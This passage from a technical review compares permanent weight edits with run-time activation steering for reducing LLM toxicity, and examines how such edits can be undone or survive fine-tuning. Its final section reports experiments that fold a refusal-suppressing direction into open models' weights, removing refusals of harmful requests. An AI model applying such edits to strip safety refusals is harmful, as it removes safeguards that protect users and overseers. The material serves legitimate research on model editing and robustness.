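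The calculation would also work with a toxicity vector, though Sun and colleagues did not try one. Ranking settings by toxicity would be risky because nonsense can count as clean text, and testing on 20 short prompts would catch only the worst failures. It is also unclear how selective the edit would be. The edits for refusal and truthfulness mostly changed a few attention heads, but the edit for reasoning length changed many MLP neurons across the model. ProFS and Model Surgery lowered toxicity by editing MLP blocks alone, so a toxicity edit might also change many MLP neurons.

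### One formula for weight updates and steering

If a weight edit and a run-time step can produce the same activations, a single theory might describe both. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write three kinds of intervention on a linear layer as

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

A local weight update changes both W and b. LoRA (low-rank adaptation, a low-compute form of fine-tuning) changes only W, by adding the product of two thin trained matrices. A steering vector changes only b. The numbers m₁ and m₂ set the strength of these changes, and an operator can vary them at run time, which is why Xu and colleagues call all three "dynamic weight updates". The formula writes the three methods in a common form, using the same algebra that folds a constant shift into a bias, but it doesn't show that they have similar effects.

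The evidence for that comes from measurements. For each prompt, Xu and colleagues take two matched answers, one that shows the target concept and one that shows its opposite, and compute the model's probability of each, P₊ and P₋. From these they define

preference = log(P₊/P₋)

utility = log[(P₊ + P₋)/(1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Suppose a model gives a polite reply a probability of 0.03 and a rude one 0.01. Its preference is 1.1 and its utility is −3.2. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.018 and 0.002, preference rises to 2.2 and utility falls to −3.9. The definition assumes that preference and utility are independent. It also assumes that the two listed answers are the only valid ones, so a model that switched to a third, equally good reply would score lower on utility.

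Xu and colleagues varied the strength of all three interventions on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using psychopathy, power-seeking and ten assorted concepts as targets. The curves had similar shapes, with preference rising almost linearly at low strength and then levelling off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions.

Their explanation rests on two assumptions. Ordinary activations lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, and the later layers handle an activation less reliably the further it is from that surface. They describe the loss of reliability by a decay factor,

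D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

with one set of m₀, L and p for positive strengths and another for negative ones. Utility follows D(m) alone, while preference follows (am + c)D(m), each plus a constant. At low strength D is nearly flat, so preference grows with m. Further out, the decay takes over.

These curves fitted the data well, mostly with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.95. However, the results are stronger evidence for the trade-off than for the proposed reason for it. The preference curve has up to nine adjustable numbers, enough to fit many smooth shapes, and Xu and colleagues refitted the curves to the test data instead of predicting it with the old values. One of those fits had an R² of only 0.70.

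Xu and colleagues' comparison of training methods is more useful for choosing between weights and activations. They trained a weight update, LoRA and a steering vector with SPLIT, an objective that rewards preference and penalises lost utility, and gave the responses a combined score from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency. On Gemma, the weight update scored 1.62, LoRA 1.64 and the steering vector 1.65. On Qwen, the scores were 1.43, 1.64 and 1.65. An untrained steering vector, computed as a difference in means, scored only 1.06 on Gemma and 1.00 on Qwen. How a developer finds the change seems to matter more than whether it acts on weights or activations. However, the comparison between weights and activations covers only trained interventions, and Xu and colleagues list safety-critical content among the areas they left largely unexplored.

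### Where weight updates and steering differ

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, ask when steering can reproduce fine-tuning. They start from the gated MLP used in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models:

MLP(h) = W_d[φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)]

Here φ is a nonlinear function, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the bracket gives the coefficients m that the down-projection W_d turns into an output. For small changes, only the first-order terms matter, and fine-tuning adds three of them. The terms (ΔW_g)h and (ΔW_u)h change the coefficients, while (ΔW_d)m changes the output directly. Steering the MLP's input by Δh adds W_gΔh and W_uΔh, which correspond to the first two terms, but adds nothing that corresponds to the third. Steering the MLP's output can supply that term.

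ProFS changes only W_d, so its entire effect is the third term. This term varies with the text, so a constant vector can't reproduce it in general. Adila and colleagues therefore use small trained adapters that compute a new correction from each activation. Their "steering" is closer to fine-tuning than CAA is.

They place the adapter after the whole layer, where it can respond to the full residual stream. A theorem gives the price of this choice. If a linear adapter there imitates a linear adapter on the MLP output, its smallest possible relative error is

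Σ σᵢ² sin²θᵢ / Σ σᵢ²

Each σᵢ is the strength of one pattern that the MLP adapter produces across the training texts, and θᵢ is the angle between that pattern and those available in the full stream. If one pattern accounts for 90% of the squared strength and has an angle of 10°, and the remaining patterns are at right angles to those in the stream, the error is about 13%.

A second result is that combining a weight edit with steering can produce outputs that neither method can produce alone. Suppose a layer receives x and returns x + F(x), where F(x) is what its MLP adds. Editing the down-projection can change the output to x + 4F(x), but leaves x unchanged. Linear steering after the layer can give 0.5x + 0.5F(x), but it scales x and F(x) by the same factor if they lie along the same direction. Using both can give 0.5x + 2F(x). This result assumes that the MLP's earlier matrices stay fixed.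 In detoxification, x would carry toxicity from earlier layers and F(x) would carry what this layer adds, so the two methods could complement each other.

Adila and colleagues tested accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks, not toxicity. Their adapters trained at most 0.04% of the parameters and came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average. LoRA scored higher on all six tests with Qwen 3 4B, although they write that their method consistently outperforms it. Training weights and activations together worked poorly at first because both learned nearly the same directions. With a constraint that kept their output directions perpendicular, the combination scored highest in three of nine tests and tied for first in two. The theory covers only small changes, so it may not apply to strong steering, which damages the text most.

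*Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) reports the only experiment with toxic text in this group. The method compares a model's activations with and without an instruction and converts the difference into fixed weight and bias changes. On the task of rewriting rude sentences from ParaDetox, a patched Gemma 3 1B without the instruction reduced toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, about the same as the original model with the instruction, but its rewrites matched the reference sentences less closely. The experiment tests how well a model cleans up someone else's sentences, not how toxic its own continuations are.

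## Which approach does less damage to the generated text?

Neither approach has yet been shown to do less damage in itself. A handful of studies test weight edits and inference-time steering on the same models for toxicity, but they mostly compare only one setting of each method. Their results suggest that the damage depends more on which directions a method weakens, and by how much, than on whether the change is made to the weights or the activations. Steering that can be folded exactly into the weights produces the same text either way, so any difference must come from steering that can't be folded in, such as gated steering, or from methods that choose different directions.

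### Meow2X and TRNE on the same five models

Beniwal and Singh developed a weight-editing method and a run-time method, and tested both on five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Their run-time method, Meow2X, reduces the outputs of whole attention or MLP blocks. To choose the blocks, it averages the activations for toxic prompts and for neutral ones at each layer, then sums the absolute differences between the two averages. It multiplies the outputs of the blocks with the largest sums by 1 − s for "deactivation" or 1 − s/2 for "dampening", where s is the strength. An "adaptive" version weakens a block more if a small share of its neurons accounts for most of the difference.

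Their weight edit, TRNE (Toxicity Reduction via Neuron Editing), makes a rank-one change to the output projection of each selected block. The table shows results for MLP edits, with the pre-edit value first. The two classifier columns give the share of responses each classifier flagged as unsafe, and perplexity is measured on WikiText-2.

| Model | Layers edited | Strength | Llama Guard (%) | PolyGuard (%) | Perplexity |
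|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 2 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 28.2 / 24.8 | 29.91 / 30.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 5 | 2.2 / 1.0 | 37.8 / 32.2 | 22.17 / 24.83 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 10 | 2 | 4.4 / 3.0 | 44.6 / 29.8 | 17.59 / 19.45 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10 | 5 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 44.8 / 38.2 | 18.19 / 35.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 20 | 2.2 / 0.0 | 39.8 / 0.0 | 22.17 / 9,297 |

TinyLlama's PolyGuard flags fell by a third with a small rise in perplexity, while Qwen's perplexity nearly doubled for a smaller reduction in flags. At strength 20, Llama produced nonsense that neither classifier flagged. The same setting raised Gemma's perplexity to 1,745, but its PolyGuard rate rose by 21 percentage points. A broken model can therefore score as completely non-toxic or as more toxic than before. Beniwal and Singh recommend strengths of 1 to 5 on three to five layers, although the TinyLlama result used ten.

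Meow2X can also raise perplexity sharply. In Llama 3.2 3B, deactivating MLP blocks raised perplexity on ParaDetox from 12.96 to 135.37, and adaptive scaling raised it from 13.56 to 139.30. Dampening raised it only from 12.99 to 21.87. Beniwal and Singh write that both dampening and adaptive scaling reliably avoid such increases, but their table contradicts this for adaptive scaling. On RealToxicityPrompts, the three settings raised perplexity by at most two points.

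These results don't show which method does less damage. Beniwal and Singh measured TRNE's perplexity on Wikipedia text and Meow2X's on the two toxicity datasets. They report only an average toxicity reduction of 25% for deactivation and dampening, not rates for individual Meow2X settings, so we can't match a Meow2X setting to a TRNE setting by toxicity. The two classifiers also give different toxicity results even for the original models.

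Some of the Meow2X figures are very noisy as well. An unmodified model has only one perplexity on a fixed text, yet Gemma's "before" value on ParaDetox ranges from 7.65 to 32.46 across nine rows of the table. If Meow2X's scaling comes before Gemma 2 normalises each block's output, the normalisation cancels the scaling, and Meow2X has almost no effect on this model.

Meow2X's factors don't depend on the text. In a Llama-type model, a developer could multiply a block's output matrix by the same factor and get the same outputs. The experiment therefore compares scaling down whole blocks with making rank-one edits, and both can be permanent.

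### Does TRNE leave neutral text alone?

TRNE is meant to be selective. Its main formula is

W_new = W − α δμ_Tᵀ/‖μ_T‖², where δ = μ_T − μ_N

Here μ_T and μ_N are the average inputs to the output projection W for toxic and neutral texts. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator. The factor μ_Tᵀ detects toxic inputs, and δ is the correction. According to Beniwal and Singh, neutral inputs pass through unchanged because they are orthogonal to μ_T.

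The formula can't be right for MLP blocks as printed, because the dimensions don't match. Suppose W is a 2 × 3 matrix that turns three inputs into two outputs. Both δ and μ_T have three entries, so δμ_Tᵀ is a 3 × 3 matrix, which can't be subtracted from W. An appendix fixes this by replacing δ with Wδ, though the algorithm listing beside it omits this step. With the fix and α = 1, the average toxic input produces Wμ_T − W(μ_T − μ_N) = Wμ_N, which is what the average neutral input produced before the edit. A larger α overshoots that output, unless a separate limit on the size of the edit takes effect.

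The appendix applies the fix only if the input and output have different lengths. In most of these models, the attention output projection is square, so δ stays unchanged. It can then be subtracted from the output, even though its coordinates belong to attention heads and the output's belong to the residual stream. Taken literally, the edit subtracts a more or less arbitrary direction. This might help explain why attention edits raised PolyGuard's rate by 4.6 points on TinyLlama and 3.6 on Llama, while MLP edits lowered it by 6.4 and 5.6. Beniwal and Singh instead attribute the increases to PolyGuard's penalty for refusals.

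The orthogonality claim fails for a simple reason. The average toxic input contains everything toxic texts share with other texts, including grammar and punctuation. In the earlier toy example, toxic activations average (3, 1) and neutral ones (1, 1). The correction for the average neutral input, relative to that for the average toxic one, is

μ_T·μ_N/‖μ_T‖² = 4/10 = 0.4

so typical neutral text gets 40% of the correction. Uppaal and colleagues found that toxic and non-toxic texts have nearly the same average activation in GPT-2. If that also holds for the inputs to these matrices, the ratio is close to 1 and TRNE acts almost like a constant shift.

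Beniwal and Singh don't report measuring the angle, but their perplexity results are an indirect test. If Wikipedia text were orthogonal to μ_T, the edit wouldn't affect it at any strength, yet perplexity rose from 22 to 9,297. A better detector would use only the part of μ_T perpendicular to μ_N, which is (1, −1) in the example. The average neutral input would then get no correction, though individual neutral texts still might.

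### EigenShift against AurA

In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) argue that a model needs some of its neurons to recognise toxic language, and that suppressing those neurons damages its general ability. Their method, EigenShift, therefore edits only the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation h into a score for each token so that the model can choose a word.

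Singular value decomposition splits the unembedding matrix into

W = UΣVᵀ

Each column v of V is a direction in the final activation, and the corresponding number in Σ sets how strongly that direction affects the scores. EigenShift measures how far the activations just before toxic and non-toxic tokens lie along each direction. It picks the k directions where the two groups differ most and multiplies their numbers in Σ by a factor α below 1, so an α of 0.5 halves their influence on the scores.

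The comparison includes AurA, which dampens neurons according to how well they detect toxicity. Shaik and colleagues measured toxicity on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Each cell gives the toxicity rate as a percentage, then perplexity.

| Model | Original | AurA | EigenShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.13 / 6.23 | 3.59 / 19.30 | 4.71 / 9.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.89 / 6.26 | 6.75 / 8.26 | 4.65 / 9.89 |
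| GPT-2 XL | 8.80 / 22.14 | 8.10 / 20.64 | 8.01 / 21.97 |
| MPT 7B | 11.13 / 6.80 | 2.83 / 7.66 | 2.33 / 6.90 |
| Falcon 7B | 9.74 / 8.99 | 2.91 / 10.29 | 3.24 / 9.33 |

EigenShift wins on both measures only for MPT. On the other four models, the method with lower toxicity has higher perplexity. To rank them anyway, Shaik and colleagues combine the two measures into one score:

score = 2Tq/(T + q), where q = 1/(1 + |P|)

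In the formula, T is the relative drop in toxicity and P is the relative change in perplexity. On Llama 2, EigenShift scores 60% and AurA 44%. The formula sets an arbitrary trade-off between toxicity and fluency, and because it uses the absolute value of P, it also penalises a drop in perplexity. A calculation error also changes the ranking on MPT, the one model where EigenShift is better on both toxicity and perplexity. AurA gets the higher score there, 94% against 88%, because the paper lists its drop in toxicity as 99.75%. A fall from 11.13 to 2.83 is a drop of 74.6%, which gives AurA a score of about 81%.

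Comparing the methods at equal toxicity avoids the arbitrary exchange rate. Shaik and colleagues also ran EigenShift on Llama 2 at several strengths, and with 1,024 directions the results were:

| α | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (%) | 8.97 | 7.27 | 5.65 | 4.71 | 1.41 |
| Perplexity | 6.23 | 6.76 | 8.73 | 9.84 | 64.91 |

AurA's toxicity of 3.59% falls between the last two columns. At that toxicity, linear interpolation puts EigenShift's perplexity at about 28. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale, which suits such a steep curve better, puts it at about 19, close to AurA's 19.3. This is a rough estimate from two points, but it suggests that EigenShift's lead on Llama 2 comes mostly from a weaker intervention.

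The sweep also gives reason to doubt the baseline toxicity rate of 11.13%. Multiplying five of the 4,096 numbers in Σ by 0.9 left perplexity at 6.23 but apparently lowered toxicity to 9.28%, and other very mild settings gave between 9.2% and 9.4%. Such small edits are unlikely to remove a sixth of the model's toxicity. The original model's rate under the sweep's conditions was probably closer to 9.4%, which would make EigenShift's true reduction about half rather than 58%.

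A method can also perform worse when a competing group runs it as a baseline. When Suau and colleagues tested their own method, AurA, on Mistral, it cut toxicity by 54% and raised perplexity from 6.24 to 6.96. Shaik and colleagues' implementation cut toxicity by 32% and raised perplexity to 8.26. The perplexity gap is far wider for the cruder edit that sets toxic neurons to zero. Suau and colleagues, who chose the number of neurons carefully, measured a perplexity of 6.78, while Shaik and colleagues measured 43,491.

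AurA's rule for selecting neurons may cause some unnecessary damage. Shaik and colleagues found that 18.6% of neurons in Llama 3.1 have an AUROC above 0.5, AurA's threshold, but only 7.1% are above 0.55. The 11.5% in between barely distinguish toxic text from other text, yet AurA reduces their output by up to a tenth.

All of these interventions can be permanent, because AurA also folds exactly into the weights. The experiment therefore compares ways of choosing what to suppress, rather than comparing weight edits with steering that must be applied at run time.

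### A run-time projection against ProFS and EigenShift

In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Himanshu Singh (not the Singh of Meow2X), Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test. They compare their run-time projection with EigenShift and ProFS (which they call DETOX), using the same toxicity classifier and WikiText perplexity for all three methods.

To find the directions to remove, they let the model continue 2,000 toxic prompts and score each continuation. They then mask one token at a time, and label the token toxic if the score drops by at least 0.5 without it. For each toxic token, they compute the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the final activation, which is the direction that would make the model more likely to choose that token. Singular value decomposition of all these gradients gives the k strongest directions, the columns of V_k, and at run time the model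 uses

h′ = h − βV_kV_kᵀh

with β between 0 and 1. In the table, each cell gives the toxicity score in per cent, then perplexity.

| Model | Original | Projection | ProFS | EigenShift | ProFS and projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.39 / 7.71 | 31.39 / 9.19 | 34.78 / 8.94 | 34.60 / 11.60 | 29.68 / 9.23 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 39.29 / 8.96 | 25.94 / 12.18 | 28.73 / 10.52 | 24.64 / 13.21 | 26.24 / 10.76 |
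| GPT-J 6B | 50.89 / 13.35 | 36.21 / 15.31 | 42.33 / 16.01 | 44.82 / 25.54 | 33.99 / 17.48 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.25 / 30.01 | 53.93 / 30.16 | 24.49 / 33.46 | 54.90 / 30.02 | 24.61 / 34.19 |

The projection beats ProFS on both measures for GPT-J. On the two Mistral models it removes more toxicity but raises perplexity more, and on GPT-2 only ProFS works. A few pairs of results happen to have almost the same toxicity, which makes their perplexities easier to compare. On Mistral 7B, ProFS and EigenShift differ by less than 0.2 points in toxicity but by 2.7 in perplexity, so two weight edits can differ much more in damage than ProFS and the projection do. On Mistral-SFT, the projection alone and the combination with ProFS both reach about 26% toxicity, but perplexity is 12.18 for the projection and 10.76 for the combination, which uses a much weaker projection.

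The projection and ProFS have nearly the same average scores across seven benchmarks. On Mistral 7B, both average 70%, compared with 69.6% for the original model and 66.3% for EigenShift.

This is also an independent test of ProFS. It confirms that the edit lowers toxicity, but ProFS did more damage than Uppaal and colleagues had found. It raised perplexity on Mistral 7B by 1.2 points, compared with 0.5 in the original paper, and on GPT-J by 2.7 points, compared with 1.3.

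The run-time projection is itself foldable, as Singh and colleagues show in their theory section. Since the final activation goes straight into the unembedding matrix, the scores are

W(h − βV_kV_kᵀh) = [W(I − βV_kV_kᵀ)]h

and a developer can store the matrix in brackets. If the model uses the same matrix for its token embeddings, as GPT-2 does, the edited version has to be a separate copy. EigenShift's edit has the same form, with 1 − α in place of β and directions taken from the unembedding matrix instead of from gradients. The projection and EigenShift therefore differ in the directions they choose and the strength they apply, and either could run in either place.

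Singh and colleagues argue that acting on activations is better in principle. Every projection of the activation corresponds to some edit of the unembedding matrix, but most edits of that matrix don't correspond to a projection. Projections are therefore a smaller family, and smaller families tend to generalise better from limited data. This is a good reason to constrain the intervention, but not a reason to prefer steering, because folding the projection into the unembedding matrix gives a weight edit from the same small family.

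The settings probably explain GPT-2's lack of response, though Singh and colleagues attribute it to the limited capacity of small models. They set k to 1,024, and GPT-2 Medium's activations have 1,024 coordinates, so V_kV_kᵀ is the identity matrix. With β = 0.1, the projection multiplies the whole activation, and so every score, by 0.9. This makes sampling slightly more random but doesn't single out toxicity. In the larger models, 1,024 directions are a quarter of the space.

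Two other versions of the projection can't be folded exactly into the weights, and they produced the best results for run-time steering. On Mistral 7B, a weaker projection at each of layers 15 to 31 gave 32.73% toxicity and a perplexity of 8.49. A gated version, which projects the last layer's activation only when a classifier predicts a toxic next token, gave 28.60% toxicity and a perplexity of 8.58. Both had lower toxicity and perplexity than ProFS, which gave 34.78% and 8.94. The gate must sometimes open on Wikipedia text, since perplexity would otherwise have stayed at the original 7.71.

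These are the strongest results in favour of steering on toxicity, but the comparison still isn't even. Singh and colleagues chose β separately for each model but used ProFS as released. They derived their projection from RealToxicityPrompts, which also supplied the test prompts, whereas ProFS was derived from Wikipedia sentences and their toxic variants. Each continuation was only 20 tokens long. In one example presented as a success, the steered model replaces a stream of swearing with the sentence "I'm a writer" three times in a row. The unsteered model also repeats itself there, but neither the toxicity score nor WikiText perplexity would detect the repetition.

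### Contrastive weight steering

Weight edits look better in experiments on other behaviours, where the edit comes from fine-tuning. Contrastive weight steering starts with two system prompts, one that makes a model show a trait, such as sycophancy, and one that makes it show the opposite. The developer collects responses under each prompt and fine-tunes a separate copy of the original model θ₀ on each set, leaving the prompts out. This gives two sets of weights, θ₊ and θ₋, and then

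w = θ₊ − θ₋

θ_new = θ₀ + αw

A negative α reduces the trait. Subtracting one copy's weight changes from the other's removes changes that both copies learn, such as the length or format of the training responses. If two weights change by (0.5, 0.3) in one copy and (−0.1, 0.3) in the other, then w = (0.6, 0). The method is a borderline case of a permanent weight edit because it requires fine-tuning, but once w exists, a developer can apply it at any strength without more training.

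Weight steering's developers compared it with persona vectors, a form of activation steering that adds a difference in mean activations. On sycophancy questions unlike the training examples, activation steering had surprisingly little effect. Weight steering did better, especially at changing an answer's content as well as its tone. When they steered towards "evil" behaviour, activation steering generalised less well to multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions. It also produced more answers that contradicted the reasoning the model had just written, which could easily go undetected in perplexity scores.

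In a further experiment, researchers trained a model on school mathematics until it never refused a question in that format, then tried to restore refusals for harmful requests phrased as maths problems. Weight steering restored the refusals, but activation steering with the same refusal data did not.

These results are about generalisation more than text quality, and none concern toxicity. The developers tested only one steering method and checked for side effects mainly with multiple-choice questions. Weight steering also benefits from gradient-based training, while the persona vector is an average. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a trained steering vector did as well as trained weight changes and far better than an untrained vector, so training may account for much of the gap between weight steering and the persona vector. Steer2Edit's trade-off curves have a similar problem, because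 that edit also selects its components more carefully than most of the steering methods do.

### How to run a fair comparison

Between them, existing papers on steering include most of what a fair test needs. *GAPS* compares gated and ungated steering at equal toxicity, and applies the same protocol to the unsteered model and every steered one. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, plot toxicity against the perplexity of the generated text and show two of the rival methods at three strengths each. They also rerun all the baselines instead of copying old scores, because Perspective API changes over time. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which gives more weight to the most useful training examples when computing a steering intervention, reports perplexity separately for Wikipedia and for the model's own text, along with MMLU scores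 and toxicity scores from two judges, but it tests each method only at full strength.

A comparison of weight edits and steering should separate the choice of direction from where the model applies it. One way is to compute a single set of toxicity directions and use it in three ways: as a permanent projection like the one in ProFS, as an ungated run-time projection at several layers, and as a gated projection. If the gated version does less damage, the gate is responsible. Each method could then also run with the directions it normally uses, to show how much that choice adds. A run-time step that can be folded into the weights needs to be compared with its folded form only to check for rounding errors.

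Every method should get the same number of tuning attempts, on prompts that the final test doesn't use. The test should cover at least five strengths per method, from almost no effect to visible damage, to give each method a curve. The methods can then be compared at, say, half the original model's toxicity by interpolating between the nearest settings, as in the Llama 2 example above.

The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish the methods. With one continuation for each of the 1,199 challenge prompts, a toxicity rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, almost as large as many of the differences between methods. Generating several continuations per prompt would reduce that margin.

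At least two classifiers should score the toxicity. If a method uses a classifier while it runs, a different one should score the result, because the method may produce toxic text that the first classifier wrongly rates as non-toxic. Saglam and Kalogerias's procedure, for example, adjusts the embeddings of a prompt, scores the new continuation for toxicity, and repeats until the score falls below 0.5.

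An evaluation of text quality should include WikiText perplexity, the perplexity of the model's own text, a measure of repetition, and comparisons by readers who don't know which method produced each output. Half the prompts should be harmless, because a gate should help most on those. These should include fiction and arguments as well as encyclopedia text, so that some of them are difficult for the gate to classify.

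The outputs should be several hundred tokens long, because a small distortion can grow as the text gets longer, as it did under constant steering in Herbster and colleagues' ten-turn conversations, and a repetitive loop may not show up in the first 20 tokens. Scoring each 100-token stretch separately would show whether an edited model's text also deteriorates over time, and whether steered text recovers when a gate turns steering off after a toxic passage.

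## Can the intervention be undone, and does it survive further training?

An operator can undo steering by switching it off. Undoing a permanent weight edit takes either a backup of the original file or a calculation that reverses the edit, and for some edits that calculation needs numbers that are no longer in the edited file. People often fine-tune a model after release, which can weaken an edit even when nobody is trying to remove it.

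### Switching steering off

Beniwal and Singh call their run-time scaling "fully reversible" and their rank-one weight edit a "persistent correction". Switching steering off restores the original model for a new request. Undoing it in the middle of a conversation takes slightly more work, because the software normally caches what the attention blocks computed from steered activations for earlier tokens. The software has to clear that cache and process the conversation again. Even then, any text the model wrote while steered remains in its input.

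Ostermann and colleagues compare ways to adapt a model on eight criteria, including reversibility, the extent to which one can undo or adjust a change without lasting side effects. They give a minus to full fine-tuning and RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses that people prefer). They give a plus to prompting, adapters, LoRA and all three kinds of steering in their table.

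According to the table's key, a plus means the literature commonly demonstrates the property. But Ostermann and colleagues write that reversibility is "rarely evaluated directly", because the answer is often trivial. The ratings are therefore based mostly on how the methods are built. LoRA, for instance, is easy to undo while its trained matrices are kept in a separate file, but harder once a developer merges them into the model. The table has no row for direct weight edits such as ProFS or Model Surgery, and one rating wouldn't fit them all.

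### Undoing a weight edit by calculation

A constant shift folded into a bias is the easiest edit to undo, because subtracting αr from the stored bias b + αr restores b. AurA's folded edit multiplies a neuron's weights by a damping factor, so dividing by that factor restores them unless it is zero.

Partial suppression of a toxicity direction d changes a writing matrix to

W′ = (I − a ddᵀ)W

with a between 0 and 1. The edited matrix writes only 1 − a times as much along d as before, and the same as before in every other direction. Dividing the remaining component by 1 − a therefore restores the original:

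W = (I + a/(1 − a) ddᵀ)W′

In the earlier example, d = (0.6, 0.8) and W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), so its component along d is dᵀW = (2, 3). Editing with a = 0.5 changes the rows to (1.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 1.8) and halves that component to (1, 1.5). The factor a/(1 − a) is 1, so the inverse adds d(1, 1.5) to the edited matrix, which restores the original rows (2, 1) and (1, 3).

The inverse becomes less reliable as a approaches 1. At a = 0.99 it multiplies the remaining component by 100, along with any rounding error in it. At a = 1, which is full orthogonalisation, it would have to divide by zero. The matrix from the example is then

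W′ = [[0.8, −0.8], [−0.6, 0.6]]

and dᵀW′ = (0, 0). Many different matrices lead to this result. One with rows (0.8, 2.2) and (−0.6, 4.6) writes (0, 5) along d instead of (2, 3), but orthogonalising it gives exactly the same W′. No calculation on W′ alone can tell which of them was the original.

A developer who saved the row dᵀW = (2, 3) before the edit can still undo it:

W = W′ + d(2, 3) = [[2, 1], [1, 3]]

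Undoing the edit requires storing one row for each edited matrix. For Llama 3 8B, these rows total about 718,000 numbers, including the row for the token embedding. They take up 1.4 megabytes at 16 bits per number, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the whole model. ProFS requires one row per deleted direction, which means ten rows for each edited matrix in Mistral 7B. DINM retunes a whole matrix by gradient descent, so to undo it a developer has to keep either the original matrix or the full difference between the two versions.

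Because of rounding, even a correct inverse may not restore the file bit for bit. If a bias of 0.0123 is shifted by 1.5, bfloat16 rounds the sum from 1.5123 to 1.5156. Subtracting 1.5 then gives 0.0156, which is about a quarter too high. Such errors may not noticeably affect the generated text, but only restoring from a backup avoids them altogether.

### Recovering the original from the edited weights alone

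Someone who has only the edited file can find d after full orthogonalisation, because it is the direction in which none of the edited matrices write anything, but they cannot recover the missing rows. Partial suppression has an inverse, but it requires d and a, which are not in the file. If the original was an open-weight model, they can download it.

Restoring a model's behaviour is a weaker goal than restoring its weights, and sometimes easier. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to restore behaviour after edits that change a single fact, such as who is chancellor of Germany. Their main experiments used ROME, which adds a rank-one matrix to one MLP projection. In a singular value decomposition of the edited weights, the added matrix tends to be prominent among the strongest components, so they deleted the top k without using any information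 about the edit.

Across 310 edits, the best choice of k restored the model's original next token in 94.5% of cases for GPT2-XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 63% for Qwen2.5 7B. Removing the new fact was easier than restoring the old one. With 15 components deleted, Llama 3 produced the new fact in only 6% of cases, but failed to produce its original answer in 20%. The deletion also removes parts of the original matrix, so it doesn't recover the original weights.

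This approach works only if the edit added a large component to the weights. It might work against a strong rank-one edit like TRNE, though Youssef and colleagues tested only factual edits. It can't work against orthogonalisation, which leaves no added component to delete.

### Fine-tuning a model after the edit

Glass and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a steering edit folded into a model's weights survives later training. They made two separate edits to each of five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and the other amplified a direction associated with brief answers. They then trained every edited model in two ways, updating all its parameters.

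The supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of the answers, or roughly 260, are refusals. The RLHF training used prompts from a dataset of human preferences, and a separate reward model scored each response. Neither dataset was designed to undo the edits.

The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused, and the average length of its answers to 300 questions that came with an instruction to be brief. Each cell lists the results for the original model, the edited model, the edited model after supervised fine-tuning, and the edited model after RLHF.

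| Model | Refusal rate | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 / 0.08 / 0.63 / 0.08 | 82.2 / 53.2 / 53.2 / 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 / 0.01 / 0.51 / 0.01 | 169.8 / 85.1 / 70.2 / 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98 / 0.04 / 0.45 / 0.03 | 129.6 / 76.0 / 64.3 / 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.99 / 0.12 / 0.86 / 0.14 | 30.8 / 17.1 / 26.8 / 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.60 / 0.04 / 0.62 / 0.10 | 126.5 / 72.1 / 128.2 / 74.5 |
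| Mean | 0.90 / 0.06 / 0.61 / 0.07 | 107.8 / 60.7 / 68.6 / 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning undid much of the refusal edit in every model. Glass and colleagues report that it removed an average of 69% of the edit's effect, compared with 2% for RLHF. The brevity edit survived RLHF in all five models and supervised fine-tuning in the three Llama models.

After the same supervised fine-tuning, unedited models refused 94% of harmful requests, and edited models still refused 33 percentage points less often. Before fine-tuning, the gap was 84 points. Fine-tuning brought the edited SOLAR's refusal rate to 0.62, close to the original model's 0.60, but the edit still had some effect, since fine-tuning raised the unedited SOLAR to 0.79.

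Controls matter for brevity too. RLHF shortened the unedited models' answers only to an average of 95.9 tokens, so it alone doesn't explain the edited models' average of 59.4. Glass and colleagues report no comparable control for supervised fine-tuning. The edited Llama 3 and 3.1 models gave even shorter answers after fine-tuning than right after the edit, and the training data may partly explain this.

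The edits lasted longer under RLHF than under supervised fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence about the methods themselves, and Glass and colleagues warn against comparing them. The datasets differed. Supervised fine-tuning showed the model complete refusals to copy, while RLHF only gave low scores to harmful answers. Supervised fine-tuning also ran for 1,024 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, whereas RLHF ran for about 420 steps at 10⁻⁶. Any of these differences could explain the result.

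Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit fades more when the training data counteracts it, since OpenOrca contains refusals but little that discourages short answers. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the number of refusals, and it doesn't explain why SOLAR lost the whole brevity edit. SOLAR and Qwen were the least stable models for both behaviours. Their refusal edits were partial, while the Llama models had full orthogonalisation, which could explain the difference in refusal. But all five models had the same kind of brevity edit, so the cause probably lies at least partly in the models themselves.

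### How a behaviour returns while the edit stays in place

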